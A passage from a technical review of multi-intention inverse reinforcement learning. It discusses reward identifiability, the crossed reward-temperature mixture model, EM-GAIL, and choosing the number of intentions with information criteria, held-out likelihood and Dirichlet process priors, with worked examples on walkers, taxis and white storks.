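where β is the discount factor and P gives the transition probabilities. The agent collects v(s) on leaving a state and pays the discounted v of the state it enters. Along any path, each payment cancels the next collection, and only the v of the first state remains. Every path from that state gains the same amount, so the agent's preferences among them stay the same.

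Suppose a driver goes from home over a bridge to the office and gets 10 points for the last leg, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the bridge he can drive on or turn back. Let v be −10 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The new reward gives 9 points for reaching the bridge, 0 for reaching the office and −10 for turning back. Drivers with the original and new rewards drive in exactly the same way, even though an analyst might describe the first as wanting to get to work and the second as liking the bridge and hating U-turns.

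Zhu and colleagues point out that a policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, plus the temperature, so a grid of 80 states has 81 free numbers.

Demonstrations cannot show how many intentions share a policy. Intentions with the same policy give every demonstration the same probability, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights.

This does not affect predictions in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, but it can affect predictions in other environments. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress that even an exactly known policy leaves a set of possible rewards, which can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the road from the bridge to the office closes, a new road opens from the bridge to the station, and a ferry starts running from home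 to the office. The first driver takes the ferry, while the second still drives to the bridge for his 9 points and goes on to the station. Demonstrations recorded after the change would show two intentions, whereas the earlier ones could show only one.

### Separating aims from consistency

Counting rewards requires picking a single reward to represent each policy. Zhu and colleagues do this with two constraints. The first is that the weighted average of the reward over the actions must be zero in every state, which rules out potential shaping. The second is that the overall size of the reward must be one, which fixes the scale. A policy then has at most one reward and one temperature. A policy that is completely random in every state has none, because its reward would have to be zero, which violates the second constraint.

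At the left-right fork, only two rewards satisfy these constraints when both actions have equal weight. One gives +1 for left and −1 for right, and the other does the reverse. Any remaining difference in behavior comes from temperature. Under the first reward, the probability of going left is 0.9 at temperature 0.91 and 0.7 at temperature 2.36. Groups that go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 therefore have the same intention at different temperatures. An algorithm that fixes the temperature, like that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, would count them as two intentions.

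The model of Zhu and colleagues has K rewards and H temperatures and pairs each reward with each temperature. With mixture weights ρ_kh that sum to one, the probability of a demonstration is

$$p(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \rho_{kh}\, p(\xi \mid \theta_k, \sigma_h)$$

The paper illustrates this with shoppers in a mall. Some want the electronics store and others the clothing store, and within each group some walk straight there while others make detours. With K = 2 and H = 2, the model describes the four kinds of shopper with two rewards and two temperatures.

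Their main theorem states that the probabilities of sufficiently long demonstrations determine K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the weights, up to the order of listing. It applies to a finite environment with known transition probabilities and reward features, where every state can be reached from every other. Each demonstrator must keep the same reward and temperature throughout. The rewards must differ from each other, as must the temperatures, and every combination of the two must occur with positive probability.

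The proof follows a single demonstrator for a very long time:

1. A soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Since every state is reachable, the demonstrator keeps returning to all of them, and the share of time spent on each state-action pair settles at a fixed value.
2. Dividing the share of a state-action pair by the total share of its state gives the probability of that action, and so the policy.
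3. Under the two constraints, the policy determines the reward and the temperature.
4. The fraction of demonstrators whose shares settle at a given set of values is the weight of that reward-temperature pair.
5. K is the number of different rewards in the resulting list, and H is the number of different temperatures.

This argument needs demonstrations of unlimited length. Zhu and colleagues then show that a finite length is enough. The probability of a demonstration can be written as a product of matrices, one for each step, with a row for each combination of reward, temperature and current state. Comparing two models with at most R reward-temperature pairs each takes a space of at most 2R|S| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states. Longer demonstrations can expose a new difference between the models only by adding a new direction to this space, and after 2R|S| − 1 steps there is no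 room for another. So two different models with KH ≤ R always differ on demonstrations of length

$$T \ge 2R|S| - 1$$

For a grid of 80 states and up to R = 4 reward-temperature pairs, the bound is 2 × 4 × 80 − 1 = 639 steps. With a single state, it becomes 2R − 1, the classical number for the repeated fork.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. For one reward and one temperature on 80 states, the bound is 159 steps, but Zhu and colleagues show that 80 are always enough, and that one is enough if demonstrations can start in any state. For the stork migrations to which they apply the model, the bound would be 189,431 steps, while the average recording has about 74. The theorem guarantees nothing for recordings that short, but it does not show that they are uninformative.

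Even when the groups are known, it can also be uncertain who belongs to which. In simulations on an 80-state grid with two rewards and two temperatures, Zhu and colleagues varied the length of the demonstrations from 10 to 2,000 steps. At 10 steps, adding more demonstrations improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting of individual demonstrations. Longer demonstrations improved both. At the fork, for example, someone who goes left, left, right has a 90% probability of belonging to the 0.9 group, and watching other people cannot make that more certain.

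The reachability condition is more restrictive than it looks, because many recordings are one-way trips. Suppose drivers start at the same place, take one of two exits and make no further choices. Some want the first destination and others the second, and 60% take the first exit. If all the drivers instead shared a slight preference for the first destination and each took its exit with probability 60%, the recordings would have the same probabilities. Each recording shows only one choice, however many steps it contains, so K = 1 fits as well as K = 2.

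### Can extra rewards replace temperatures?

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their constraints, adding rewards cannot replace using multiple temperatures. If the demonstrations have at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps, a mixture of K rewards and two or more temperatures never has the same distribution as a mixture of KH rewards with one common temperature.

Their example has one state and three actions, a, b and c. One reward favours a and the other favours b. People choose their favourite with probability 0.98 at the low temperature and 0.4 at the high one. Ninety percent of people favour a, and the two temperatures are equally common. Over three choices, the sequence a, a, a has a probability of 45.4%, and a, b, c has a probability of 1.8%. A mixture with a single shared temperature cannot match both probabilities, because the first requires a low temperature and the second a high one. If the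 temperature is low enough for a, a, a to reach 45.4%, then a, b, c can reach at most 1.5%, whatever the rewards and weights.

This result holds only if the size of the rewards is fixed. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the reward, so if reward size is free, KH rewards of various sizes at one temperature reproduce the crossed mixture exactly. The 2011 algorithm allows this because it fixes the temperature and lets the reward weights grow. The two models then describe the same population and differ only in the number of intentions, which for four kinds of shopper is two in one model and four in the other.

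So the theorem identifies K only if we first decide that people who want the same things share an intention, even when some pursue them more consistently than others. That decision seems sensible for shoppers or birds, but demonstrations cannot show whether someone acts more consistently because they care more or make fewer mistakes.

The same caveat applies to a comparison in their simulations. The training data were 300 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, generated from two rewards and two temperatures. A model with four rewards and one shared temperature predicted new demonstrations slightly worse than the crossed model, with a median loss of about 0.0022 in log likelihood per action, or 2.2 per demonstration. The four rewards were all restricted to size one. Without that restriction, the four-reward model could have matched the crossed model, but with more parameters.

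### Demonstrations that share part of the way

Different intentions often lead to the same behaviour for a while. In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) give the example of a driver with three possible destinations, all reached by the same road up to the first exit. They use the term "shared pair" for a state-action pair that occurs under several intentions.

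An algorithm that computes responsibilities for whole demonstrations can handle this. If the drivers behave alike on the common road, that stretch multiplies the likelihood by the same factor under every intention. The factor cancels from the responsibilities, so only the rest of the trip distinguishes the intentions. But the common stretch also gives no evidence about K, so a recording with 600 shared steps and two choices that depend on the destination is only as informative about K as the two choices alone.

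Overlap does more harm in methods that evaluate one state-action pair at a time. InfoGAIL's bonus for recognisable behaviour is proportional to the log of the probability that a separate network assigns to the right category. On a road shared by three destinations, even a perfect network can assign only 1/3 to each. A policy that imitates the experts perfectly on that road therefore loses log 3 (about 1.1) times the weight of the bonus at each step, compared with a road that only one intention uses. Bighashdel and colleagues show that the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of intentions that share the pair.

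Their alternative, EM-GAIL, combines expectation-maximisation with adversarial imitation. It repeats three steps:

1. Each intention has its own policy, which generates behaviour with a known label. A network learns to predict the label from single state-action pairs and then estimates the responsibilities for the experts' pairs.
2. For each intention, a discriminator learns to tell the experts' pairs, weighted by their responsibilities, from those that the policy generated.
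3. Each policy trains to fool its own discriminator.

The reward no longer contains a bonus for being recognisable, so shared pairs are not penalised. Bighashdel and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which the discriminators are optimal and the predicted intentions match the true ones. The proof does not show that the algorithm will find the true intentions.

The method was tested on four simulated robots. In this version of Reacher, the arm has to touch one of several coloured balls. The table shows the percentage of the experts' state-action pairs that each method assigned to the right intention. The Gaussian mixture is a standard clustering method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group of points.

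| Intentions in Reacher | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 88.9% | 62.8% | 52.6% |
| InfoGAIL | 98.3% | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| EM-GAIL | 99.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |

With two intentions, EM-GAIL's advantage over InfoGAIL is small here, and there is none on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The advantage appears when more intentions share the same space. A simulated driving task, where the researchers could move two destinations closer together, gave a similar result. InfoGAIL imitated the drivers well until the overlap passed a certain level and then got worse, while EM-GAIL stayed about the same. Each experiment had only four runs, but the gap on Reacher is too large to explain by chance.

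In all these tests, the researchers gave EM-GAIL the correct number of intentions, and they name an unknown number as the next problem to solve. Judging pairs one at a time would make that problem harder because it discards the information that the same person made several choices, which was the only evidence of two groups at the fork. The driving task keeps a little of this information because each state includes the driver's last five positions.

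## Can an information criterion or held-out data choose the number?

Even when unlimited demonstrations would reveal the number of intentions, a few hundred may not. The usual approach is to try several numbers and compare them:

1. List the candidates, for example K = 1 to 6.
2. For each candidate, run EM from many starting points and keep the run with the highest likelihood.
3. Score each of these fits in a way that does not automatically favour a larger K.
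4. Choose the K with the best score.

Statisticians have several standard scores for step 3. They tend to agree when the choice is easy, that is, when the intentions are very different and the demonstrations are long.

### What each score rewards

Let ℓ be the log likelihood of the best fit with K intentions, d the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and z_ik the responsibilities. Three of the scores add a penalty to −2ℓ, and the lowest total wins:

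$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ell + 2d$$

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + d \log n$$

$$\mathrm{ICL} = \mathrm{BIC} - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik} \log z_{ik}$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) favors models expected to predict new data well. A model's log likelihood is higher on the data used to estimate it than on new data, by roughly one unit per parameter. The term 2d, where d is the number of parameters, corrects for this.

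The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favors models under which the data are probable on average over all parameter values, not only at the best ones. As data accumulate, a smaller share of those values fits well, so each extra parameter lowers the average more. This is why the BIC's penalty per parameter is log n, where n is the number of observations. With eight or more observations, this penalty is larger than the AIC's, which is always 2.

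The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) also rewards a clear grouping. Its last term is zero if every demonstration belongs to one intention with certainty, and grows as the responsibilities become more even.

Held-out likelihood measures prediction directly. The analyst fits the model to some of the demonstrations and computes the log likelihood of the others. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits until every demonstration has been held out. This avoids counting parameters, which helps when a neural network represents the reward. But all recordings of one person should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise an intention that merely describes that person's habits will seem to predict well.

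These scores can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose 40 walkers each pass three forks. Seven of them never go left, eleven go left once, eleven twice and eleven three times. Two equal groups would produce counts close to these if one group went left with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. The best-fitting single intention gives a 0.55 probability of going left. The best-fitting pair gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.32, with weights of 0.46 and 0.54.

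| | One intention | Two intentions | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 1 | 3 | |
| Log likelihood | −82.6 | −79.0 | |
| AIC | 167.2 | 163.9 | two |
| BIC | 168.8 | 169.0 | one |
| ICL | 168.8 | 198.4 | one |
| Held-out log likelihood, leaving out one walker at a time | −84.2 | −82.2 | two |

Adding a second intention improves the BIC's fit term by 7.2 but raises its penalty by 7.4, so the BIC selects one intention. With 80 walkers in the same proportions, the improvement doubles to 14.4 but the added penalty rises only to 8.8, so the BIC selects two.

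Adding walkers does not help the ICL choose the correct number of intentions. Each one adds 0.18 to the improvement in fit but 0.73 to the penalty for unclear grouping, because three turns are too few to show which group a walker belongs to. Someone who goes left twice, for example, has a 59% chance of belonging to the first group. The penalty correctly reflects that these walks cannot be sorted reliably, but it would lead the ICL to the wrong number of intentions for any number of three-fork walks. Longer walks would solve the problem by providing more evidence about each walker's group.

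### One bad run can decide the comparison

All the penalties assume that ℓ is the highest likelihood possible at that K. If EM gets stuck below that maximum at the true K but reaches the maximum at a neighbouring K, the criterion can select the neighbouring K.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, measured how much the starting point matters. In their test world, an agent crosses a grid with lanes of water, dirt and grass. Each of three intentions favours one kind of ground, which costs 1 point per cell, while the other two cost 10. The researchers gave EM 100 unlabelled demonstrations and the correct K. They compared random starting values with a warm start:

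1. For each demonstration, add up the features along the path, discounting later steps. The features record the type of ground, so the result is a short list of numbers.
2. Sort these lists into K groups with k-means.
3. Use each group's share of the demonstrations as its mixture weight, and solve one IRL problem per group to get its reward.
4. Run EM from there.

The table shows averages over 100 randomly generated worlds, and lower is better in every row. The grouping error is 0 for a perfect grouping and 1 for a useless one. The reward error is the value an agent would lose by following the learned rewards instead of the true ones. Snoswell and colleagues match learned rewards to true ones in the way that makes this loss smallest. One reward can be matched in part to several others, so the measure also works when K is wrong.

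| | Random start | Warm start | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM rounds | 17.2 | 3.4 | – |
| Negative log likelihood on new demonstrations | 20.05 | 19.65 | 19.65 |
| Grouping error | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Reward error | 6.75 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

Snoswell and colleagues call the likelihoods equivalent, and the difference is small compared with the variation between worlds, but it is large for the purpose of choosing K. The figures appear to be averages per demonstration. If the training data show a similar gap, 0.40 per demonstration adds up to 40 units of log likelihood over 100 demonstrations, or 80 points of BIC. Another intention in this world adds five reward weights and one mixture weight, which raises the BIC penalty by 6 × log 100, or about 28 points. A good start at one K and a poor start at the next could therefore distort the comparison by almost three times that penalty.

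A warm start does not remove this danger. Snoswell and colleagues prove that their warm start is near-optimal when the groups are far enough apart in feature space, but they mean that another round of EM would hardly change the responsibilities, which is true at any local maximum, including a bad one. The separation condition also concerns the real groups. With three real groups and K = 4, k-means has to split one of them somewhere, so the start may be excellent for K = 3 but mediocre for K = 4.

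One safeguard that takes little computation is to use the copying trick as an extra start. The analyst takes the best fit with K intentions, copies one of them, moves the copies slightly apart and runs EM for K + 1 from there. If no run finds a better fit, the analyst can keep the one with the unmodified copy.

Snoswell and colleagues also varied K while keeping the true number of intentions at three. The grouping error was lowest at K = 3 and the reward error levelled off there, but they report that the negative log likelihood generally rose with K. If that likelihood was measured on new demonstrations and the rise began at K = 1, choosing K by held-out likelihood would have given too few intentions.

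### BIC when the true model is a candidate

The most direct test of BIC for this purpose comes from Zhu and colleagues. Their crossed model pairs K rewards with H temperatures. The algorithm first uses the pooled data to find one reward and temperature that roughly reproduce everyone's average behaviour. It then places K rewards symmetrically around that reward, at various angles, spaces the temperatures evenly on a log scale and gives every combination the same weight. It can drop the weaker starts after a few rounds of EM, and it keeps the converged run with the highest likelihood.

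In the simulations, the demonstrators moved around a grid of 80 cells towards one, two or three corners. Zhu and colleagues generated 300 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, fitted all 16 combinations of one to four rewards and one to four temperatures, and chose the combination with the lowest BIC. They repeated this 50 times for each of five true models.

| True rewards and temperatures | Both numbers right | Number of rewards right |
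|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 3 and 1 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 2 and 2 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 2 and 3 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 3 and 2 | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

This is a very good result, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated demonstrators followed exactly the kind of model that the researchers fitted, with the same features, known transitions and discount factor, and the true combination was always among the 16 candidates.

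The demonstrations were also long. With two temperatures, a further reward adds five parameters here and increases the penalty by 5 × log 300, or 28.5 points. The data contain 300,000 actions, so an improvement of 0.00005 in log likelihood per action is enough to offset that increase. With so much data, the criterion is unlikely to select a model with too few rewards. Zhu and colleagues report no such test with short demonstrations.

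The weakest result, 45 of 50, may come from the search rather than the BIC. In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures and measured only the quality of the rewards. With two rewards and two temperatures, lengthening the 300 demonstrations from 100 to 2,000 steps reduced the average reward error from 0.045 to 0.011. With three rewards and two temperatures, the same change increased the error from 0.067 to 0.179. The standard deviation also rose, from 0.03 to 0.24, so some runs had large errors while others had small ones. Longer demonstrations contain more information, so they are unlikely to make the best fit worse. They probably make the likelihood steeper around each local maximum, so that the search gets stuck more often.

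The ICL would probably do worse than the BIC on such data. With two rewards and four temperatures, the algorithm recovered the rewards almost perfectly (error 0.02) from 300 demonstrations of 1,000 steps. But its adjusted Rand index for sorting new demonstrations into the eight combinations was only 0.46, because neighbouring temperatures produce similar behaviour. The ICL would penalise this uncertainty even though the model is correct. An analyst who cares only about intentions could avoid part of the problem by first summing the responsibilities over temperatures.

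### Three or four kinds of stork

Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to white storks, for which nobody knows the true number of intentions. The data are GPS tracks of 79 birds from southwest Germany between August and October. Some birds appear in several years, and each bird's season counts as a separate demonstration, called a bird-year. The 140 bird-years contain 10,343 daily transitions. The map has 7,893 cells, each 20 kilometres wide, and every day a stork either stays in its cell or moves in one of eight directions. The reward has five features: the expected coordinates of the next day's position, their squares, and whether the bird stays.

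Zhu and colleagues fitted 20 combinations. The table gives the BIC of each as a difference from the lowest.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 710.68 | 290.81 | 179.08 | 198.16 | 203.96 |
| H = 2 | 281.33 | 82.42 | 32.33 | 24.68 | 47.40 |
| H = 3 | 220.21 | 43.69 | 1.75 | 0 | 24.82 |
| H = 4 | 178.21 | 42.78 | 21.89 | 13.78 | 5.73 |

The model with four rewards and three temperatures has the lowest BIC. Birds in two of the groups fly southwest, one group directly and the other with more stops. Most birds in the third group stay in the north, and birds in the fourth fly far south, some beyond the Sahara.

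At K = 3, allowing a second temperature improves the BIC by 147 points, which is overwhelming evidence for more than one temperature. The evidence for a fourth reward is weak, because three rewards with three temperatures are only 1.75 points behind. If two models were equally likely beforehand, half their difference in BIC approximates the log of the odds between them, so the odds are e^0.875, or about 2.4 to 1, in favor of four rewards. Across the whole table, the same approximation gives probabilities of about 68% for four rewards, 28% for three and 4% for five.

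The preferred K also depends on H. BIC is lowest at K = 3 with one temperature, at K = 4 with two or three, and at K = 5 with four. An analyst who fixed a single temperature in advance, as in the 2011 algorithm, and kept the rewards at a common size would have reported three intentions.

The count would change again if the rewards could have any size. When Zhu and colleagues assign each bird-year to its most probable combination of reward and temperature, three of the twelve combinations have no bird-years. A model with one fixed temperature and free reward sizes would need nine rewards to describe the other nine combinations, and would have 53 free parameters instead of 30. Its BIC penalty would be 114 points larger, though it would describe the birds in the same way.

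The model did not use the storks' ages, so age provides an independent check on the groups. Each additional year of age lowers a stork's probability of belonging to the direct southwestern group by 5.5 percentage points and raises its probability of belonging to the northern group by 10.8 points. Both effects are statistically clear, so these two groups probably reflect something real. But a model with three rewards might separate them just as well. The far-southern group contains only six bird-years, and the age data do not show whether it needs a separate reward.

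### What counts as one observation?

The BIC depends on the sample size n, which can be counted in at least three ways for the storks. Zhu and colleagues use the 140 bird-years, but one could also use the 79 birds or the 10,343 transitions.

Their table contains enough information to redo the choice, because n appears only in the penalty. The crossed model has

$$d = K(p-1) + H + KH - 1$$

free parameters, where p is the number of features. Each reward has p − 1 free weights because its size is fixed, each temperature adds one parameter, and the KH mixture weights sum to one. With p = 5, three rewards and three temperatures take 23 parameters, four and three take 30, and five and four take 43. Subtracting d × log 140 from each published value leaves −2ℓ, up to a constant that is the same for every model. Adding a new penalty then gives a new ranking.

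The next table shows the three leading combinations, again as differences from the lowest of all 20. Zhu and colleagues report only the row for bird-years. The other rows are recalculations that keep the fitted likelihoods and change only the penalty.

| Penalty | Cost per parameter | K = 3, H = 3 | K = 4, H = 3 | K = 5, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 54.9 | 32.5 | 0 |
| BIC, n = 79 birds | 4.37 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
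| BIC, n = 140 bird-years | 4.94 | 1.75 | 0 | 5.73 |
| BIC, n = 10,343 transitions | 9.24 | 0 | 28.4 | 90.0 |

So the same fits support three, four or five intentions. Four intentions score best only if n is between about 90 and 180. With the AIC or with n = 79, the lowest score is at the largest K and H that Zhu and colleagues tried, so an even larger model might score better.

There are reasons for each way of counting. The formula assumes n independent observations, and two seasons of the same stork are hardly independent. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of Portuguese storks in which adults changed their migration strategy in only 3 of 113 pairs of consecutive years. This is a reason to count birds. But a consistent analysis would then also give each bird one reward for all its seasons, which would change the likelihoods as well as the penalty. The row for 79 birds therefore shows how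 sensitive the chosen number of intentions is to the way of counting, but it is not a corrected result.

Transitions matter because the parameters are not all estimated from the same data. A mixture weight is the share of demonstrations in a group, so its estimate becomes more precise only with more demonstrations. The estimate of a reward becomes more precise with every daily decision of the birds that follow it. One could therefore use a penalty of log 140 for each mixture weight and log 10,343 for each reward weight and temperature. With this mixed penalty, three rewards and three temperatures score best, 15.5 points ahead of four rewards and three temperatures. But the penalty is too large for small groups. Six bird-years contain about 440 transitions, and log 440 is 6.1, while log 10,343 is 9.2. A penalty that accounted for this would reduce the lead of three rewards.

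The fitted likelihoods also raise doubt. Without the penalty, the model with three rewards and four temperatures has a log likelihood 0.19 lower than the model with three rewards and three temperatures. The larger model contains the smaller one, so it should fit at least as well. The algorithm can impose a minimum on the mixture weights, which might explain such a small gap. Otherwise, the search missed a better fit.

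The corner of the table also shows an odd jump in log likelihood. Adding a reward to the model with four rewards and three temperatures raises the log likelihood by 4.9, and adding a temperature raises it by 5.5, but adding both raises it by 29.3. Such a jump can be real, but it would also appear if the searches for the two intermediate models had stopped at poor local maxima.

A small gain in log likelihood from a better search could change which combination has the lowest BIC. A gain of 0.9 would be enough for three rewards and three temperatures, and a gain of 6.9 for four and four, if the current winner's log likelihood stayed the same. The choice of four rewards over three is therefore close to arbitrary.

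### How applied studies chose the number

Other studies of real behaviour did less to determine K. Snoswell and colleagues fitted their model to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. The 24 features describe road type, number of lanes and part of the city, each multiplied by the distance driven. They saw that drivers took different routes between the same places, but they had no labels. Before learning any reward, they clustered the trips by their feature totals, using a Gaussian mixture that determines the number of clusters itself. The result was about three clusters, and they used K = 3 from then on.

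This count describes clusters in the features and may have little to do with intentions. A trip through the eastern suburbs has a high eastern total whether the driver likes those streets or the passenger lives there. Snoswell and colleagues also say that the trips substantially violate their assumption of separate clusters, so even the number of clusters is uncertain. The learned rewards make sense, with 85% to 90% of drivers sharing a preference for roads with higher speed limits, but this preference would probably also appear with two or four intentions.

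The same paper names the BIC and cross-validation as ways to estimate K. The researchers had already split the taxi data into eight folds to measure the likelihood of new trips, but they report that likelihood only for K = 3. Computing time may be one reason, since a single fit from a random start took over three hours on average. Fitting six values of K with ten random starts each would take more than eight days, even if larger models took no longer than K = 3, and repeating this on eight folds would take over two months.

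Computing time is less of an obstacle for the method in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020). If a policy is optimal for a reward, small changes to the policy cannot increase the expected reward, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. The method estimates from the demonstrations how each reward feature contributes to this gradient, then looks for reward weights that make the contributions cancel, allowing for estimation error, so it never has to solve a decision process. On a small grid with puddles, it took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for the 2011 algorithm.

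The grid experiment also shows why K matters to this method. Some agents with the same reward avoided the puddles by going up first, and others by going down first. With K set to the correct number, two, the method put these agents in one group and recovered their reward. It could not recover the reward from an agent that always went up first. With K = 3, the method might have put the two routes in separate groups and failed to recover their reward.

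In a real application, Ramponi and colleagues used 14 Twitter accounts to study why people retweet. They described each decision by the popularity of the tweet, the number of recent retweets and the time since the last one. The method assumes that K is known, and they set it to three without reporting how they chose it. The resulting groups have four, six and four members. In one group of four, which consists of a bot, a company and two HR managers, popularity has a weight of 0.78.

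That makes the group believable, but it does not show that there are three intentions. Popularity is also the largest weight in another group, at 0.56, and a model with two intentions might have merged the two groups. The method computes a likelihood for the estimated gradients, though not for the retweets, so BIC could have been used to compare the models. If each account counts as one observation, a third intention would have to raise the log likelihood by 4.0 to justify its three extra parameters. Ramponi and colleagues do not report whether it did.

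## Can a Dirichlet process infer the number?

A Dirichlet process covers all values of K in a single model, whereas information criteria need a separate fit for each one. It is a prior over mixtures that puts no upper limit on the number of components, so K becomes an unknown to infer along with the rewards and the grouping. Ferguson defined the process in 1973. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford describe it as an infinite-dimensional version of the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that sum to one.

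### The Chinese restaurant process

Statisticians usually explain this prior with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. The first customer sits down at the first table. Every later customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, α, called the concentration parameter. In IRL the customers are demonstrations and the tables are clusters, and each new cluster draws a reward at random from a base distribution. If cluster k already has n_k of the first n − 1 demonstrations, then for demonstration n

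$$P(\text{join cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{open a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule from an ordinary mixture with K intentions. It gives the K mixture weights a Dirichlet prior with parameter α/K and averages over them. The probability of joining cluster k is then (n_k + α/K) / (n − 1 + α). As K grows, the α/K term vanishes for each occupied cluster, but the empty clusters become so numerous that their combined probability approaches α / (n − 1 + α).

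The probability of a grouping does not depend on the order in which the demonstrations arrive. An algorithm can therefore remove any demonstration from its cluster, treat it as the last to arrive, and assign it to a cluster again.

### What α says about K

A user of this prior does not enter K, but α already implies an expected number of clusters. The expected number for n demonstrations is the sum of their probabilities of opening a new one:

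$$E[K] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i}$$

The table shows this number before the model has seen any behaviour.

| Demonstrations | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 30.5 |

The University of Illinois' *Bayesian Methods in NLP* approximates the expected number of clusters as α log(1 + n/α), which rises with α but only logarithmically with n. Because it never stops rising, the estimate may not settle on the true number as data accumulate.

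The differences are larger for particular values of K. With 20 demonstrations, the prior probability of exactly two clusters is about 18% at α = 1 and 0.04% at α = 5.

The prior also favours unequal clusters, because a new demonstration is more likely to join a larger cluster. If 20 demonstrations form two clusters, a split of 19 to 1 is about ten times as probable as a split of 10 to 10. This may suit data with rare intentions, such as the threats in the train station, but most experiments use groups of equal size.

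### How behaviour changes the odds

The likelihood of a demonstration can outweigh the prior. An existing cluster's posterior weight is n_k times the probability of the demonstration under that cluster's reward, while a new cluster's weight is α times the average of that probability over all rewards in the base distribution.

Suppose one cluster has 12 walkers and goes left with probability 0.8, and another has 7 and goes left with probability 0.3. The next walker goes left at all three forks. The existing clusters get weights of 12 × 0.512 = 6.14 and 7 × 0.027 = 0.19. If the base distribution is uniform over the probability of going left, the average probability of three lefts in a new cluster is 1/4, so its weight is α/4. The probability that the walker starts a new cluster is then 4% at α = 1 and 16% at α = 5. If the walker instead goes left at 30 forks in a row, that probability rises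 to 68% at α = 1 and 92% at α = 5. The choice of α therefore matters less when demonstrations are long.

The base distribution also affects the number of clusters. Widening it to cover more rewards usually makes new clusters rarer, because most of the added rewards predict the behaviour badly and so lower the average likelihood.

According to seminar notes from Columbia University, the variance within clusters affects the number of clusters in a Gaussian mixture much more than α does. A small variance leads to many clusters because each can cover only a few points. In IRL, the temperature has a similar role. At a low temperature, even small deviations from the best action are improbable, so a slightly erratic demonstrator may need a separate cluster. According to the same notes, a small α concentrates the posterior on one or two clusters when there is little data.

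### Choi and Kim's sampler

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combines the Dirichlet process with Bayesian IRL. The Chinese restaurant process assigns each demonstration to a cluster, and each cluster draws its reward weights from a prior, such as a normal distribution centered at zero. Each demonstration then follows the soft-optimal policy for its cluster's reward at a fixed temperature. The reward stays the same throughout a demonstration, whereas *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) can assign observations within one demonstration to different rewards.

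Computing the posterior exactly would mean adding up all possible groupings, and 20 demonstrations have about 52 trillion. Choi and Kim use Metropolis-Hastings sampling instead, which makes random changes and keeps some of them:

1. Start with any grouping and one reward per cluster.
2. Take a demonstration and propose a cluster for it by the restaurant rule, ignoring its behaviour. If the proposal is a new cluster, draw a reward for it from the prior.
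3. Accept the proposal if the demonstration is more probable under the proposed reward than under its current one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. If the current reward gives the demonstration a probability of 0.128 and the proposed one gives 0.063, the chance of acceptance is 49%.
4. Do the same for every other demonstration. A cluster disappears when its last member leaves.
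5. For each cluster, propose a new reward by moving the old one slightly in the direction that increases its posterior probability and adding some noise. Accept or reject this proposal by a similar test.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, this chain visits every combination of grouping and rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. If the chain has three clusters in 70% of the rounds, the estimated probability of three intentions is 70%. Step 5 needs only a gradient, while EM solves a full IRL problem for every cluster in every round. In a timing test on a grid, Choi and Kim's sampler converged much faster than EM.

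The model also allows a new demonstrator to have a reward that nobody in the training data had. For one sampled grouping, the estimated reward behind a new demonstration is approximately

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\alpha\, p(\xi_{\text{new}} \mid \hat\theta)\,\hat\theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, p(\xi_{\text{new}} \mid \theta_k)\,\theta_k\right]$$

where θ̂ is the reward with the highest posterior probability given the new demonstration alone, and Z makes the weights sum to one. The full estimate combines all sampled groupings. Using θ̂ in place of an average over the prior saves computation but tends to exaggerate the evidence for a new intention. For a walker who goes left three times, the best-fitting probability of going left is 1, which gives the walk a likelihood of 1, while the average over the base distribution was 1/4.

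### Did the sampler win because it inferred K?

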